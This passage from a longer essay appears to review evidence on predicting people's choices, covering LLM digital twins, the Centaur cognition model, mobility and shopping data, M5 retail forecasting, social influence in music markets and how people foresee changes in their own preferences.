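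The two best-known tests of digital twins seem to contradict each other, largely because they measured success differently and had the twins predict different things. In one, twins built from long interviews matched people's survey answers almost as well as those people matched their own answers when they retook the survey. In the other, twins built from 500 survey answers were no more accurate than twins built from only basic facts such as age, sex and income.

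### Interviews with a thousand Americans

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life and opinions. They then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances), filled in a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

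The results are usually reported as the twins' accuracy divided by people's own consistency in repeating their answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives the figures from an earlier version of the study. On the General Social Survey, twins given the interview scored 83%, those given both the interview and survey answers scored 86%, and those given only demographic facts scored 74%. If a woman repeats 80 of her 100 answers two weeks later and her twin matches 66 of the originals, the twin scores 66/80, or about 83%, rather than 66%.

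The latest version of the study uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives the share of answers that each method matched exactly.

| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Commonest answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Twin with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
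| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

The second row is the baseline for interpreting the others. Someone who knew nothing about any individual and always gave the most common answer would match 59.3% of answers. That is 75% of people's own consistency, so a score of 74% for demographic twins need not reflect any knowledge of individuals.

A fairer measure, like the completeness score for theories of choice, counts only the improvement over a naive guess. Guessing the most common answer is 20.2 percentage points less accurate than people are at repeating their own answers. Demographic facts close about a twentieth of this gap, the interview closes half, and the interview and survey together close two-thirds. This is good evidence that people's opinions are related closely enough for a stranger to infer many of them from the others.

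People's own consistency is a useful benchmark, but predictions can exceed it. Suppose a man has an 80% chance of saying yes each time he is asked a question. He will give the same answer on two occasions only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a forecaster who always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. A twin could therefore predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them, though none of these twins did.

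Some of the twins' success came from looking answers up. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but people still stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions in their interviews. For about four in ten, the model could draw on something in the interview to infer an answer. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Both kinds of prediction are useful to a planner, but looking up an answer is easier than working out what somebody would think about something new.

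The economic games were a harder test, because they asked people to share, trust or cooperate with real money at stake. The two-hour interviews had helped the model predict what people would say about religion or the police, but adding interviews and surveys didn't improve its predictions in the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, demographic twins were off by 0.27 on average, and twins with the interview and survey were off by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, while people's own choices differed from their earlier ones by only 0.21.

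(Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth holds shares in it. They collected the data before founding it. Researchers can apply for access to the survey responses, but not to the interviews.)

### Nineteen new studies

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a digital twin of each member of a panel of Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, knowledge, finances and shopping. They then invited the panel back for 19 new studies, in which 1,784 people took part. The team registered the studies' 164 outcomes in advance, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

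Twins with the full data had an average accuracy of 0.748. Twins with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

These figures can't be compared directly with Park and colleagues' percentages, because Peng and colleagues gave credit for near misses. Their score is

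accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the person's answer and the twin's) / (range of the scale).

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. A twin that always answers 4 can't score below 0.5 on any question. Because wrong answers earn partial credit, random answers would earn most of the 0.748, and that score doesn't mean the twin was right three times out of four. The personal data raised the score by 0.014.

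For each question, Peng and colleagues also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. A correlation of 1 would mean the twins' answers rose and fell exactly in line with people's, and 0 would mean they were no guide to who scored higher. The average was about 0.20 for full twins and 0.145 for demographic twins.

A correlation of 0.20 means that a straight-line forecast can account for 4% of the variation between people, since that share is the square of the correlation (0.20² = 0.04). If the answers follow a bell curve, it also means that the twins would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

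The full data improved the correlation but hardly changed the accuracy. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two hypothetical people who have similar demographics and rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics alone might answer 3 for both. Twins built from the full data might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still wrong by one point each time. The better ordering would help a shop choose which customers to send a voucher, but it would be of little use to a planner deciding how much to make unless someone also corrected predictions that were consistently too high or too low.

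### Why the two results look so different

Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated them across questions for each person, instead of across people for each question. Suppose a survey asks people how much they like twenty foods, and nearly everyone rates bread highly and spoonfuls of wasabi poorly. If a model predicted the average rating of each food for everyone, its predictions would correlate strongly with each person's answers, but they could not show which of two people liked wasabi more.

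In Park and colleagues' personality results, demographic twins' predictions were off by an average of 0.65 points on a five-point scale, even though they had a correlation of 0.73 with people's actual scores. Giving everybody the sample's average scores would have produced the same error. With the interview and survey, the correlation rose to 0.86 and the error fell to 0.47, so the extra data helped the model tell people apart.

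The studies also tested their twins on different kinds of question. Park and colleagues' survey twins were given a person's other answers to a questionnaire and predicted the missing ones, and the interviews covered many of the same subjects. Peng and colleagues' twins predicted reactions to new material, sometimes on subjects their data barely covered. In Park and colleagues' study, the economic games were furthest from the twins' data, and the extra information did not improve predictions there either.

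The choice of model seems less important. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for their main results but also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the best average correlation was 0.232. The results are compatible if twins are good at filling gaps in subjects their data already covers and poor at predicting choices in new ones. A planner could then make fairly good guesses about a new brand of coffee but much worse guesses about a new kind of product.

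### How twins differ from the people they copy

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The first is that twins are too alike. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average a full twin's answers were closer to those of the model with no personal data than to those of the person it represented. The second is stereotyping. Full twins' answers were even closer to those of the demographic twins, so although the model had hundreds of answers about each person, it apparently relied heavily on their age, politics and income.

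Twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. A planner who relied on them would make more mistakes about poorer households, which would also be the least able to afford alternatives, if there were any.

The fourth distortion is ideological. Twins were more trusting of other people than their humans were, and more relaxed about technology, for example accepting hiring by algorithm more readily. (How such biases affect estimates for whole groups is a separate question.)

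Finally, twins were too rational and too well informed, lacking some common biases and giving correct answers that people didn't know. People tend to stick with whichever option is already selected, which is called the default effect. In one comparison, twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment but none in a new one, presumably because the model's training data described the classic. A high score on well-known experiments is therefore weak evidence that a model will predict what people do in situations nobody has written about.

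Park and colleagues checked for several of these distortions in their latest version. Their demographic twins clearly showed the first distortion, matching a generic twin's answers 75% of the time and their own human's 61% of the time. Twins given the interview and survey matched the generic twin 64% of the time and their own human 73% of the time. They also leaned slightly towards the actual person, whereas the demographic twins had leaned towards the demographic stereotype, and their accuracy varied less between education and income groups. But they were still too rational in the economic games. The first two distortions therefore seem to depend on having the right data for the question, whereas excessive rationality may come from how companies train these models.

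### Attempts to build better twins

Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins from data collected for other purposes, as a company or government would usually have to. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. They took 500 people, held back 183 questions for testing, and gave three freely downloadable models up to 766 other answers from each person.

One model's predictions improved with more data. It scored 65–66% with no personal information, 70.6% with demographic facts and 76.2% with all the answers, on a measure that, like Peng and colleagues', gives partial credit on scales. The best score from any combination of model and method was 78.8%. The best correlation, calculated across people as in the mega-study, was 0.59, which accounts for about 35% of the variation between people. If the answers follow a bell curve, that correlation means putting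 roughly 70% of pairs of people in the right order.

This is much better than 0.20, and the test questions probably explain a lot of the difference. Kinzinger and Hartmann drew them at random from the same survey as the training answers. Only about seven of the 183 questions concerned attitudes, values and personality. The rest covered topics such as employment, housing, migration, income and health, where one fact often implies another. Someone who has reported a mortgage, for example, is unlikely to report paying rent. The result shows that ordinary records can reveal a lot about a person's circumstances, which a planner would need to know, but it is much weaker evidence that they can reveal preferences.

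Two studies by overlapping teams come closer to what a planner would want. Both used the panel from the mega-study, whose members had said whether they would buy each of 40 products at a displayed price, such as a box of fruit juice pouches for $9.43. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) tested predictions for 30 people and 20 products that were new to its method. A model given a person's full survey history predicted 56–57% of these answers correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. People repeated their own answers 85% of the time.

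Deng and colleagues then replaced the long history with a short profile. Their system, trained on other people and products, built it from only seven survey questions about how hard people found it to limit their spending and how much they disliked commonplace brands. Accuracy rose to 62–63%. Larger models given the full history did no better, so the model seems to have had trouble finding the useful evidence among hundreds of irrelevant answers. But even the improved twins closed only about a third of the gap between chance and people's own consistency, and they predicted only whether people said they would buy.

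Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, reorganised people's survey histories into their background, how they make decisions and what they value. This improved prediction accuracy by only about 1.2 percentage points. Nearly all the gain came from the section on values, which included people's budgets and what they had said they would pay for other things. The gain appeared mainly in questions about products and prices.

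*Your Reviews Replicate You* (Xuan, Hwang and Lee, 2026) reports a much higher accuracy, 87.73%, for digital twins that predicted users' preferences from their past Reddit posts. Enthusiasts who write about computer monitors often say which features they care about, whereas most shoppers write nothing comparable about everyday purchases such as bread.

Training a model on other people's answers to the same question also improves predictions. Park and colleagues used this method to raise accuracy on the General Social Survey to 75.2%. That is nearly four-fifths of the way from the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer to the rate at which people repeat their own answers. A planner could use this method only for products that some households had already tried.

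### A model trained on ten million choices

Psychology experiments record what people choose rather than what they say in surveys, though usually in artificial tasks. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 trained to predict such choices. The paper's dataset contains more than 10 million choices, written out as text, that about 60,000 people made in 160 experiments, including gambling on slot machines, memory tests and learning to sort objects.

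Centaur was tested on a tenth of the participants, whose data had been held back from training. It predicted their choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments where both were tested. Its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what the person actually did, was 0.44, against 0.56 for the specialised models. Converted back into probabilities (e^−0.44 and e^−0.56), these averages mean that Centaur typically gave a 64% probability to the choice the person made, while the specialised models gave it 57%.

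Centaur also did well on experiments it had not trained on. One changed a familiar story about spaceships to a story about magic carpets, another used three slot machines in a game that normally has two, and the last tested logical reasoning, which was absent from the training data. These results are better evidence of generalisation than most twins have provided, because the model had to apply what it had learned to tasks with different rules.

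But in these tests Centaur usually predicted each choice after seeing all the person's earlier choices in the same experiment. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu argue that much of its advantage comes from patterns in these sequences, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. They found that Centaur still beat the specialised models without a description of the task, but did worse than them on other tasks when it couldn't see past choices.

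Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar check on four tasks where Centaur had done especially well. In one condition they removed the instructions, and in another they replaced them with an instruction to always press the J key. A person following that instruction would press J every time, but Centaur kept predicting the original participants' choices, and beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the sequence of keys pressed, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two tasks.

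Centaur did worse in all these conditions than with the full text, so its predictions depended partly on the task. Using people's habits is also a legitimate way to predict their choices, as when a supermarket expects a household to buy its usual coffee. But this method runs into Lucas's problem when the rules change. A model whose predictions barely depend on the instructions would still predict the usual purchase if coffee were rationed.

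Other critics say that Centaur behaves unlike a person when tested outside ordinary experiments. *Centaur: A model without a theory* reports "wildly implausible behaviour" in response to simple changes or absurd instructions, and adds that predicting behaviour successfully doesn't explain it. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times very different from people's. A planner could use predictions without an explanation, but would need to know when they were about to fail, and an explanation is one of the few ways to find out.

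Several of Centaur's creators later helped to assemble a larger collection with about 208,000 participants. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues report that Centaur still predicted choices in new tasks better than the model it was built on, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Giving ordinary language models information about the person, including their age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers where available, made almost no difference to their predictions, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. The transcripts already contained people's earlier responses in the same session, which may have provided most of the information the models could use.

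The same study found that training a raw language model to be a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting people, and that the effect is larger in newer models. Most researchers build twins from assistants, which may be one reason the twins are too rational.

### Where people go and which shops they visit

Records of everyday behaviour avoid the problem of people saying one thing and doing another. The most famous claim based on such records is that human movement is 93% predictable. It comes from *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (2010), in which Chaoming Song, Albert-László Barabási and colleagues studied three months of mobile phone records from about 50,000 people.

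They began by measuring the entropy of each person's movements, S, which is the uncertainty that remains about where the person will be next, given the pattern of where they have been. It came to about 0.8 bits for a typical user, equivalent to choosing at random between fewer than two places (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). They then used an inequality from information theory to work out the highest accuracy, Π, that any forecaster could achieve. For someone who visits N places, Π solves

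S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1).

With 50 places and an entropy of 0.76 bits, a perfect method could predict a person's location from these records at most 93% of the time. A simple rule that guessed each person's usual location for that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time.

Predicting which phone mast someone would be near in the next hour was also an easy task. Most people spend most hours at home or at work, so predicting that they will stay put is usually right. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2018), by Cuttone, Lehmann and González, followed more than 400 people with more precise location data and found that predicting the next place they would go was much harder. Between 20% and 25% of their moves were to places they had not yet visited during the study.

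Even a perfect forecast of someone's movements would reveal little about what they prefer. A night-shift worker who hates the job is just as easy to locate as one who loves it, and a prisoner is even easier to locate because they have little choice about where they go. The 93% figure mostly reflects how much jobs, homes and the need for sleep constrain people's movements.

Spending records are closer to preferences. *The Predictability of Consumer Visitation Patterns* (Krumme, Pentland and colleagues, 2013) used bank customers' transactions to study which shops people visited. Over months, people divided their visits among shops in a regular way, but the order of the visits was much less regular, so the next shop was hard to predict. A household might go to the supermarket, the chemist and the petrol station every week, but in an order that varies with the school run.

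That irregularity would matter little to a planner who needs to know how much petrol to deliver each week, not whether someone fills up before or after buying bread. It matters more to an advertiser trying to reach someone just before a purchase. The same records can therefore support a good or a poor forecast, depending on the period it covers.

### What goes into the basket

In predicting what a household will buy in a shop, the important difference is between products it has bought before and products that are new to it. In a public dataset from Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, about three in five items were repeat purchases. A forecaster can predict many of these by listing the products the household buys most often.

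*A Next Basket Recommendation Reality Check* (Li et al., 2023) compared several elaborate methods for predicting a shopper's next basket with simple rules of this kind. The simple rules were often competitive. Repeat purchases were far easier to predict than new ones, and some methods that appeared better overall were mainly better at recommending things people already bought.

An overall accuracy figure can hide whether a model predicts new purchases or only repeats. Suppose a household's next basket has 20 items, 12 of them repeats. A model that predicts nine of the repeats and none of the new items has found 45% of the basket. A second model that predicts eight repeats and one new item gets the same score, but only the second has learned anything about what the household might want beyond its habits. For the loyalty card household, the first model would do well at predicting the ground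 coffee but could not predict the jar of wasabi.

Some of the new items will be experiments, which may be as hard to predict as the exploratory choices in the slot machine games. Others may depend on facts the shop doesn't have, such as that somebody saw a recipe the night before. A central system with access to more records might predict those.

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu et al., 2025) used nearly 32,000 sessions from an online shop to test how well language models predict a customer's next action, such as the exact link they would click or the words they would search for. The best model without special training got about 12% right. A small model trained on other sessions got about 17%. Training also made it much better at predicting whether a session would end in a purchase, though it still made many errors.

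There are many possible next clicks, so 17% is far better than chance. Models have also improved a good deal since early 2025. But with real customers spending real money, the models did much worse than survey scores of 70% or more might suggest. A shopper chooses among thousands of products, with several routes to each, rather than a handful of survey answers.

### Predicting what will happen to people

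If Stigler and Becker are right that tastes are fixed, a planner has to forecast changes in people's circumstances. A family that loses its home or a parent's income will soon buy different things. The best-known attempt to predict such events is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*.

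The organisers had data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine. They asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, and whether a parent had lost a job. The teams could use any method, and the organisers tested their predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

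The best predictions accounted for about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and only about 5% for the other four outcomes. They were barely better than those of a simple model that used four variables chosen by an expert. Twenty per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, so the predictions had some value, but thousands of facts about a family's past did little to help predict whether it would be evicted.

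These results predate modern language models, and six years is a long time to look ahead. A planner who could see this month's bank balances would have a better chance of spotting a family about to fall behind on the rent. But that forecast would still come shortly before the event, and planners have to make some decisions, such as how many flats to build, years earlier.

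## Whether a crowd is easier to predict than a person

A planner deciding how many flats to build needs to know how many families will need a home, not which family will be evicted. Such forecasts can be good even when forecasts about each family are poor, provided the errors cancel when added together.

### Which errors cancel

Suppose each of a million households has a 30% chance of buying a pint of milk today, and each decides independently. The best guess about any one household is that it won't buy, and that guess is wrong 30% of the time. But the expected total is 300,000 pints, with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 460. On about nineteen days in twenty, the total will be within 0.3% of the forecast, because unexpected purchases mostly offset unexpected refusals.

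The planner doesn't need the right probability for each household either. If the planner's figure is 0.02 too high for half of them and 0.02 too low for the other half, the total is unaffected. If the true probability is 0.32 for everyone, however, the forecast misses by 20,000 pints, more than forty times the typical error from chance. For N households with a true probability p, when the planner's figure is wrong by b for all of them, the expected squared error of the total is

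N·p(1 − p) + (N·b)².

The first term comes from chance and the second from the shared mistake. With ten times as many households, the first term is ten times larger and the second a hundred times larger, so in a big population the shared mistake accounts for nearly all of the total.

Shared causes also keep individual errors from cancelling out, even when the probability is right on average. If the weather or a rumour creates a correlation of 0.001 between any two households' purchases, the standard deviation of the total rises from about 460 to about 14,500.

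The digital twins in the mega-study were weak guides to individuals, and averaging their answers did not cancel their errors because the twins tended to make the same mistakes. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer differed from people's average answer by 0.352 standard deviations across the 164 outcomes, and the gap was statistically significant for 105 of them. The average of n randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of 1/n, in units of the squared standard deviation. Since 0.352² is about 0.12, the twins' average was about as accurate as the average of eight people, though Peng and colleagues put the figure at roughly ten. Adding more twins would not help, because they all run on the same model and share its biases. A sample of fifty real people would give a better estimate of the average.

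### What Walmart sold

*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the M5 competition, the standard test of retail forecasting. The organisers released more than five years of daily sales for 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores, with prices and a calendar of events. They asked 5,507 teams to forecast the next 28 days for every product in every store, then summed these forecasts by department, store and state, and across all sales.

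The error measure compares each forecast with how much sales usually change from one day to the next:

error = √(average squared forecast error ÷ average squared day-to-day change in past sales).

The winner, a South Korean undergraduate called YeonJun Im, averaged the forecasts of several models built from decision trees. His errors were as follows.

| What he forecast | Number of series | Error |
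|---|---|---|
| All sales | 1 | 0.199 |
| Sales in one state | 3 | 0.310 |
| Sales in one store | 10 | 0.400 |
| One department in one store | 70 | 0.573 |
| One product, all stores | 3,049 | 0.966 |
| One product in one store | 30,490 | 0.884 |

Each score measures forecast error relative to the day-to-day change in that row's own sales, not as a percentage. Total sales follow a predictable weekly pattern, so a forecaster's error can be much smaller than the day-to-day change. A single product's sales are mostly noise. If they varied at random around a fixed average, a forecaster who knew that average exactly would still score about 0.71. Because each row is scaled differently, the last row's lower score doesn't show that one product is easier to forecast in one store than in all ten.

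The best teams also improved on an older method much more for total sales, where there was more of a pattern to find, than for individual products. The older method, exponential smoothing, forecasts from a weighted average of past sales, and it beat 92.5% of the teams. The fifty best teams improved on it by an average of 40% for total sales, but by only about 3% for individual products. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) reports that the winner's improvement was 22.4% overall, but 3.4% for single products in single stores.

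Walmart's customers don't seem to be unusual. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2021) found only small differences between the Walmart sales and those of the Ecuadorian grocery chain Corporación Favorita and a large Greek supermarket chain.

Sales totals are sometimes harder to predict than sales of individual products. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (Iyer and Dabbeeru, 2026) tested newer methods on data from four retailers, including Walmart and Favorita. The safest forecast was the average of a decision-tree model and a neural network. At Favorita, its error was 0.278 for whole stores and larger groupings, and 0.653 for individual products. But for soft drinks at Dominick's, a Chicago chain, the error was higher for the larger groupings (0.754) than for individual products (0.547). For snack crackers, the errors were 1.071 and 0.508.

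Promotions may be part of the reason. Dominick's sold 55% of its soft drinks on some kind of deal, and a model that is wrong about how shoppers respond to deals is likely to be wrong in a similar way in every store, so the errors add up. Promotions can't be the whole explanation, because other heavily promoted goods, such as frozen entrées, didn't show the reversal.

### Simulated shoppers and real sales

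A planner could also try to simulate the people in a crowd. In *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing*, Huang and Wang (2026) prompted a language model, GPT-5-mini, to answer as each of 50 types of H&M customer. Given a picture and description of a pair of trousers, the model estimated the probability that each type of customer would buy them at various prices. In one example, it gave a regular customer a 95% chance of buying a pair of jeans at $11.99, which is implausibly high for any single product.

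Huang and Wang therefore used real sales of 60 products to estimate how many customers of each type there were, then predicted daily sales of 40 others. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.44 purchases a day, the same as a statistical model's that used the pictures and descriptions without simulating anyone's answers. When they also rescaled the language model's probabilities to fit real sales, the error fell to 1.38. Simulating shoppers thus reduced the error by about 4% compared with the statistical model, but only after this rescaling.

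Even this test was fairly easy for the simulation. The 100 products were H&M's best-selling online trousers among those that had sold at five or more prices, so the test left out the flops that a planner would most want to avoid. Huang and Wang also tested how well their method set prices, but their own simulator generated the demand, so the result is weak evidence about real customers.

*MALLES* (2026) reports a similar test on 1,000 real sales records, in which language models had to choose products and predict how much of each the customer ordered. One method chose products with a hit rate of 0.80, slightly better than the paper's own method, but it made large errors in the quantities, which are mainly what a planner needs.

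### Products with no history

On five of their data sets, Iyer and Dabbeeru left a fifth of the products out of training, then used the models to forecast sales of those products. The decision trees' forecasts came to only 66% to 93% of actual sales. Because these forecasts were consistently too low, adding the products together would not have cancelled the errors. The neural network did much better, at 89% to 104%. But the models' inputs included recent sales of the left-out products, and a new product has no recent sales.

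Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models*, studied launches directly, using the sales of 86 Intel processors. Their method combines the new chip's features, the sales histories of similar chips and any early sales. Its average error was 14,520 chips a week for forecasts one to eight weeks ahead, about a third of average weekly orders (43,370), and 19,960, or nearly half, for nine to sixteen weeks ahead. The Bass model, a classic account of how new products spread from early adopters to imitators, had an average error of 30,820 even for one to eight weeks ahead.

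This is real progress, but a new processor is about the easiest kind of launch to predict, because Intel can describe it by its speed, number of cores and price, and has sold many others like it. In a second study, on the popularity of downloadable language models, Zhou and colleagues found that removing the histories of similar products raised the prediction error by 13%, while removing the list of features raised it by 5%. The first camera phone had few similar predecessors, so a forecast would have had little of this history to use.

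### Shocks

The M5 teams worked between March and June 2020, but they were forecasting sales made in 2016. The test period included Memorial Day, part of Ramadan and the basketball finals, all of which were in the calendar. While the teams were working, shoppers were emptying shelves of toilet paper and flour, and hardly anybody was buying plane tickets. A model fitted to sales from 2019 could not have predicted these changes.

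A large population gives no protection against such a shock, because the shock changes everyone's behaviour at once. If a lockdown raises each household's probability of buying milk from 0.3 to 0.45, the forecast is 150,000 pints too low, an error over 300 times the typical error from chance. On the first day, a supermarket chain would make the same mistake as a central planner. After that, how well each does depends on how quickly it notices the mistake and what it can do about it.

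People panic-buy partly because others are buying, which complicates prediction further. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predictability of Complex Systems* that such interactions can amplify or dampen a disturbance. Researchers may then know how these disturbances usually turn out, but not how large the response to the next one will be.

### Songs that became hits in one world and not another

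The best evidence on goods whose appeal depends on what others choose comes from the Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many earlier participants in their own "world" had downloaded each song. Salganik and colleagues randomly assigned these people to one of eight worlds. Every world began with the same songs, no downloads and the same sort of audience, so any large differences between them had to come from people influencing one another.

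A song's share of downloads varied more between these worlds than between groups of people who had chosen independently. It varied even more in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Popular songs also took a larger share of downloads when people could see what others had chosen. Quality still mattered somewhat, since the songs that did best among independent listeners rarely did badly in these worlds and those that did worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

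Salganik and colleagues conclude that more information about the songs or the listeners could not have removed this unpredictability. That seems right for forecasts made before anyone has chosen. Even complete knowledge of every participant's taste would have produced the same forecast for all eight worlds, but their charts differed. A forecaster who watched the first few hundred downloads in one world might have predicted its chart better.

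Downloads were free and participants could not talk to one another, so the experiment can't show how much social influence affects ordinary purchases. Salganik and colleagues expect the influence to be stronger in real cultural markets, which also have critics and advertising, though it is presumably much weaker for groceries such as milk.

A planner who published the charts could also change which songs became popular. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' apparent popularity, so that the least popular seemed the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. As with the bread makers, a planner's forecast of a hit might come true because the planner announced it.

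### Consistent people, inconsistent total

Even when people don't influence one another, a crowd of consistent individuals may not behave like one consistent individual. Suppose one man eats only apples and another eats only pears. In the first week, apples cost £1 and pears £2. The apple eater has £1 and buys one apple, while the pear eater has £4 and buys two pears. In the second week, the prices swap and so do the men's incomes, so the apple eater buys two apples and the pear eater buys one pear. Each man is consistent, but their combined purchases are the same as those of the earlier shopper, whose two baskets no single ranking could explain.

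In the early 1970s, the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved how far this can go. They considered an economy in which people earn their incomes by selling things they own, so that a change in prices makes some people richer and others poorer. They looked at excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people want to buy minus the amount they want to sell. If everyone has a consistent ranking of the usual kind, total excess demand must have three properties:

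- It changes smoothly, without jumps, as prices change.
- It stays the same if every price doubles.
- The purchases people plan are worth the same in total as the sales they plan.

Consistency in individual consumers guarantees almost nothing else about their total demand. Any pattern of total demand with these properties could come from some set of consistent consumers, at least as long as no price is close to zero. For example, total demand for a good could rise when its price rises, or supply could equal demand at several different sets of prices.

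The theorem shows only what is possible, so real totals need not be erratic, and Walmart's were quite regular in the M5 results. A forecaster can extrapolate from past totals even if the crowd has no single ranking, as long as prices and incomes stay roughly the same. Even people who choose inconsistently can add up to a very steady total.

The theorem matters more for large changes. A planner who knows only that every household chooses consistently cannot deduce how total demand will respond to new prices. The planner also needs to know whose income will rise and whose will fall. Consistency also does not guarantee that supply and demand will eventually balance if the planner raises the price of whatever runs short, as Lange's board would. Ordinary markets lack this guarantee too, so this is not an argument for one system over the other.

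### The right total in the wrong place

Forecasting how much milk a million households will buy is much easier than stocking the right amount in each store. Suppose the households are split evenly among a thousand stores. Expected sales at each store are 300 pints, give or take about 14. To have roughly a 98% chance of not running out, each store needs about 29 spare pints, or 29,000 across all the stores. A single store serving all the households would need only about 900.

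The problem is worse for goods that sell slowly. Iyer and Dabbeeru tested how well models could predict the chance of a product selling nothing in a given store and period. At three of their four retailers, no model did better than a simple count of how often that had happened before.

Sending goods directly to households would require still more knowledge. If a planner knew only that 300,000 of the million households wanted milk, and sent a pint to 300,000 households at random, about 210,000 pints would go to households that didn't want one. Stores don't have to predict who will want milk, because customers come and take it. Flats are harder to hand out this way, because each one can go to only one household and people seldom move. A planner might build exactly as many flats with gardens as there are families who want them, and still give half of those flats to families who would have preferred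 the cupboards.

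## How preferences change over years

A block of flats stands for decades, and residents' preferences can change in that time. A family that wants a garden today may prefer more cupboard space once the children have left home. A planner could ask residents what they will want in ten years, but the residents may not know.

### How well people foresee their own changes

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argued that people underestimate how much they will change. They recruited 7,130 adults through the website of a French television programme and asked for their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, and the name of their best friend. They randomly chose some people to say whether each answer would have been the same ten years earlier, and others to say whether it would be the same ten years later. They then compared, for example, the predictions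 of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, since both concern the same decade of life. The older people remembered more changes than the younger people predicted.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg objected that people can expect to change without being able to say how. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) gives the example of someone who scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion and expects to move 15 points up or down. Their best prediction is still 50, which looks like a prediction of no change. Berreby, writing for Big Think, applies the objection to the five favourites. Suppose a woman thinks each of her favourites has a 40% chance of changing. She expects two changes, but "the same" is still her best answer to every question.

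In a follow-up that mostly avoids this problem, Quoidbach and colleagues asked 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would change. People again expected less change than older people remembered, but the question wasn't about preferences.

Another of their experiments measured the mistake in money. People said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others would pay only $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago perform that week. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, replies that the second group knew things the first group couldn't, such as whether the band's later albums were any good. He also criticises the research for relying on people's memories instead of following them over time.

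*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) tracked 155 students for a year and 203 new graduates for four months. Participants' personalities, values and test scores changed more than they had predicted, by an average of 0.72 standard deviations. Some of that gap is probably noise. People answer a little differently from one sitting to the next even if nothing has changed, but participants gave their current answers and their predictions in the same sitting. Every measure showed the general pattern except a ten-question personality test, which was also more reliable than the five-question version.

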